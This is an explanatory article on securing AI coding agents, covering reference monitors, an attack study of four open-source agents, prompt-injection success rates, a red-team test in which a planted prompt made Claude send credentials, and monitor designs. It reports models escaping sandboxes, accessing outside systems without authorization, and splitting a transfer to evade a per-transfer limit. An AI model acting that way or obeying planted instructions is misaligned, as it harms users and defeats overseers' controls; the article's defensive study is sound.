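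Security engineers call the component that checks requests a reference monitor. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) says it must check every request, resist tampering and be verifiable. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) adds that the checking is complete only if the agent has no other way to act, so the agent must also be isolated. "The agent" here includes the model, the harness and every process they start.

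In Sovereign Execution Broker, a design for cloud infrastructure, the service rejects changes from anyone who doesn't hold the broker's credentials, so an agent that reaches the service through an unguarded connection still can't change anything. This is harder to arrange for a repository like Dana's, because her colleagues also need to push to it.

Even a system's designer can miss some of the routes an agent can take into it. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gateway inside an operating system kernel that checks agents' tool calls. The paper's first version claimed that all 123 routes from the agent to the system were checked. The current version withdraws that claim, because a rebuilt test found 59 routes, of which only 43 were checked. It still reports that every tool call is checked, but it lists six system-call routes that have no check yet.

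### Four agents and nine protections

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, looked for similar gaps in agents that people already use. They checked OpenClaw and three similar open-source assistants against nine protections found in operating systems. They left out coding agents such as Claude Code, which they consider more tightly controlled.

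| Operating-system protection | Equivalent for an agent | What the study found |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed interface to the hardware | Fixed tools that nobody can replace | Even NemoClaw, which restricts file paths, let skills redirect trusted tools |
| Process isolation | A separate context for each tool and user | Missing from all four |
| Sandboxing | Limits on what tools and skills can reach | NemoClaw confined the whole agent, and IronClaw only some tools |
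| Application privileges | Separate permissions for each skill | IronClaw had four broad permissions, and precise ones were rare |
| Network filtering | Limits on websites, services and message recipients | NemoClaw had the broadest filter, and IronClaw had a list of sites for its tools |
| Memory-safe programming languages | The same, for the harness | IronClaw's core was in Rust |
| Small trusted computing base | A harness with few functions in its core | Nanobot's main loop had fewer than 6,000 lines |
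| Protected logs | Logs that the agent can't alter | Most agents used ordinary files that skills could overwrite |
| Data execution prevention, which stops the processor from running data as code | Keeping untrusted text separate from instructions | No agent had a complete solution |

The researchers then tried 16 attacks on each agent in a virtual machine, which they reset between tests. They monitored the machine's kernel to see what had happened, instead of relying on the agent's reply. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

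| Agent | Main aim | Succeeded | Failed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | Running OpenClaw inside a sandbox | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | Security | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | Little code | 7 | 8 | 1 |

NemoClaw's sandbox surrounded the whole agent and protected its code and the credentials stored on the computer. But all five attacks on the separation between users, skills and memory succeeded, because these shared the same space inside the sandbox. All four agents let one user obtain another's data and sent messages to people outside the conversation. They also checked file access at the same privilege level as the code that processed untrusted input, so a flaw in that code could affect the checks.

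Most of the tests used Qwen3.5, a model that anyone can download. When Pirch and colleagues switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, six of the seven successful attacks on IronClaw still worked, but only five of the 16 on OpenClaw did. They conclude that a substantial part of the attacks depended little on the choice of model. That fits IronClaw better than OpenClaw, where the stronger model evidently provided much of the protection. The OpenClaw figure may be an underestimate, because the researchers made little effort to reword the attacks that failed.

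The study mostly used recommended default settings, though the researchers turned on Nanobot's sandbox. A careful administrator could do better, and the developers may have fixed some of the flaws since the researchers reported them. Several of the protections that one agent lacked already existed in another, so developers could improve security considerably by combining them, without new research.

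### Established components and newer ones

Hypervisors, seccomp filters and gVisor held up better in Anthropic's products than the company's newer software. Anthropic says this is because attackers have tested the established components for many years, and developers have fixed the flaws those attacks exposed.

This is one company's experience with a small number of incidents. Flaws in a hypervisor are also harder to find than flaws in a new proxy, so a lack of reported hypervisor flaws is only moderate evidence that none exist. One of Anthropic's main examples, the proxy that let stolen files reach an approved domain, was arguably a policy failure, because the code correctly applied a rule that was too broad.

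Claude Code's start-up process provides a clearer example of faulty enforcement. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in which Claude Code processed input from a project before the user had agreed to trust the project. In the most direct case, it loaded the project's settings, which could include commands to run, before displaying the trust prompt, so the prompt came too late to protect the user. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle therefore has to cover start-up.

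Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before it reads or runs a project's configuration. The company advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its settings as cautiously as they would treat a request from the internet.

### Credentials sent out in 24 of 25 runs

Correct enforcement code doesn't help if the policy permits the harmful action. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested this by persuading an employee to start Claude Code with a malicious prompt. The prompt looked routine but included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of those runs.

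The result measures how reliably one carefully written prompt worked, so it can't be used to estimate how often Claude would obey others. It still exposes a weakness in defences that depend on the model detecting instructions that conflict with what the user wants, because here the instructions came from the user. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same instructions would have followed them too.

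Either of two narrower permissions would have stopped the leak. The sandbox could have hidden the credential file, or an egress control could have blocked the unknown server. The employee already believed the task was legitimate, so asking them to approve the connection might not have helped.

A policy can also allow too much because the program applying it lacks a relevant fact. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) studies cases where the user is allowed to call a tool, but whether a particular call is acceptable depends on information stored elsewhere. For example, Dana's agent may have permission to email her colleagues, while a separate document system records which of them can see a certain test log. In its tests, agents sometimes avoided the violation, sometimes committed it and sometimes failed at harmless tasks. A policy engine could look up the missing facts,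 but it would then have to trust the systems that supply them.

### How often prompt injection succeeds

Model developers also measure how often planted text misleads an agent. Anthropic reports that a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. After 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker learns from earlier failures, the rate was 5 to 6 percent.

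Repetition alone can produce an increase of that size. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 0.1 percent and *n* is 100, that chance is about 9.5 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, since attacks always fail in some situations and succeed easily in others, but a low success rate per attempt still gives limited protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

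Later results cover other models. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder. Those for Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from Anthropic's own report on Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 |
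| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not quoted | 20.0% within 15 |

The last three models took the same test. Opus 4.7 took a different one, so its lower single-attempt rate doesn't mean it is safer than Opus 5.

Attack success rates also depend heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that in a coding environment, 7.03 percent of single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, or 2.09 percent with added safeguards. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of direct attacks in chat but 3.77 percent of those hidden in outside content. The 3.77 percent figure is more relevant to Dana's agent, which reads websites and other people's code.

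The best result so far is for browser agents. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. That is a large improvement, but if 1% of scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would still include none of them more than a quarter of the time.

An attacker can also reach many agents with the same text. If 1,000 agents read an altered documentation page and each had a 0.2 percent chance of obeying the planted text, two would obey it on average. An agent that saves the text in its long-term memory reads it again at the start of later sessions and may obey it then.

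### Agents that look for another way

An agent can try to get around its limits even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic says Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, apparently trying to be helpful. It also reports that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways around restrictions. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all acknowledged in 2026 that their models had accessed outside computer systems without authorization during research or security tests, and all but OpenAI blamed misconfigured test environments.

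ClawLess's assumption that an agent may mount sophisticated attacks therefore seems reasonable for the most capable models, even when their users have ordinary goals.

### Permitted actions that add up to harm

Sometimes every action passes a correct check and the result is still wrong. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a model that had to move $2,000 under a limit of $1,000 per transfer. It refused when it had no tools, but made two transfers of $1,000 when given a transfer tool, although nobody had attacked it. A rule that limits totals, like those in Dogwood, could prevent this, but only if someone anticipates the need for it.

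*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) proposes combining the policies of all the tools in a session into one set of controls before work starts. *ToolGuardian* (2026) also checks how data would move between tools. In its case study, an agent may query a database and may update a project on GitHub, but it may not update the project after querying the database, because database records would flow to an outside service. A rule based only on the order of the calls will also block updates that contain no records.

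*Kairos* (2026) explains why these mistakes are hard to avoid. A monitor that can only allow or refuse an action has to decide as soon as the agent proposes it. The right decision may depend on where the data came from, which the monitor can only estimate, and on the user's intent, which nobody can fully specify in advance. The monitor must therefore lean towards either blocking legitimate work or letting attacks through.

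Kairos also lets the monitor hold an action while the agent continues. This works for Dana's pull request, because no later step in the task depends on it, but not for fetching a documentation page, because the agent needs the contents to continue. If the monitor later refuses a held action, it has to notify the agent, which might otherwise carry on as if the action had happened.

No monitor of the agent's own actions can catch all harm. For example, the agent may alter a file it is permitted to write, and the harm may occur only later, when Dana's editor runs that file.

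### Adding layers or reducing code

Saltzer and Schroeder offer support both to engineers who want several overlapping limits and to those who want as little trusted code as possible. Their principle of separation of privilege favours requiring two keys, so that no single accident or deception is enough to cause harm. They also favour a small and simple design, which they call economy of mechanism, because somebody has to inspect the code line by line for mistakes that ordinary use doesn't reveal, and this is feasible only if there isn't much of it.

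If one attack in 100 gets past a sandbox and one in 100 gets past a proxy, only one in 10,000 gets past both, provided that the two fail independently. Layers often fail together, though. One mistake in the harness could loosen both policies, and the same planted text might mislead two models that read it. Layers help most when they work differently. In the credential test, a block on unknown servers would have worked even though the model was completely fooled.

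Claude Code's auto mode is an example of an extra layer of protection. It misses some overeager actions, but it blocks only about 0.4 percent of harmless commands.

The objection to layers is strongest when the new layer has powers of its own. A Landlock rule can only remove access, so a mistake in the rule usually leaves Dana no worse off than before she added it. But if an attacker takes control of a proxy that decrypts traffic and holds her GitHub token, the attacker gains powers the agent never had. Some layers remove access but also add risk. Bubblewrap, for example, relies on user namespaces, which expose additional kernel code to attack.

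A small codebase alone doesn't guarantee security. Nanobot has a short main loop, but seven of the 16 attacks still succeeded against it. Pirch and colleagues point out that moving functions out of a trusted core helps only if they then run with fewer privileges. seL4's proofs give much stronger assurance than a low line count, but they cover a kernel, not a proxy that has to interpret Git requests.

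For Dana, the kernel's sandbox is the easiest layer to justify, because her laptop already depends on that kernel. A proxy adds more risk, but if its only token is limited to the project's repository, a flaw in the proxy can't expose her other repositories.
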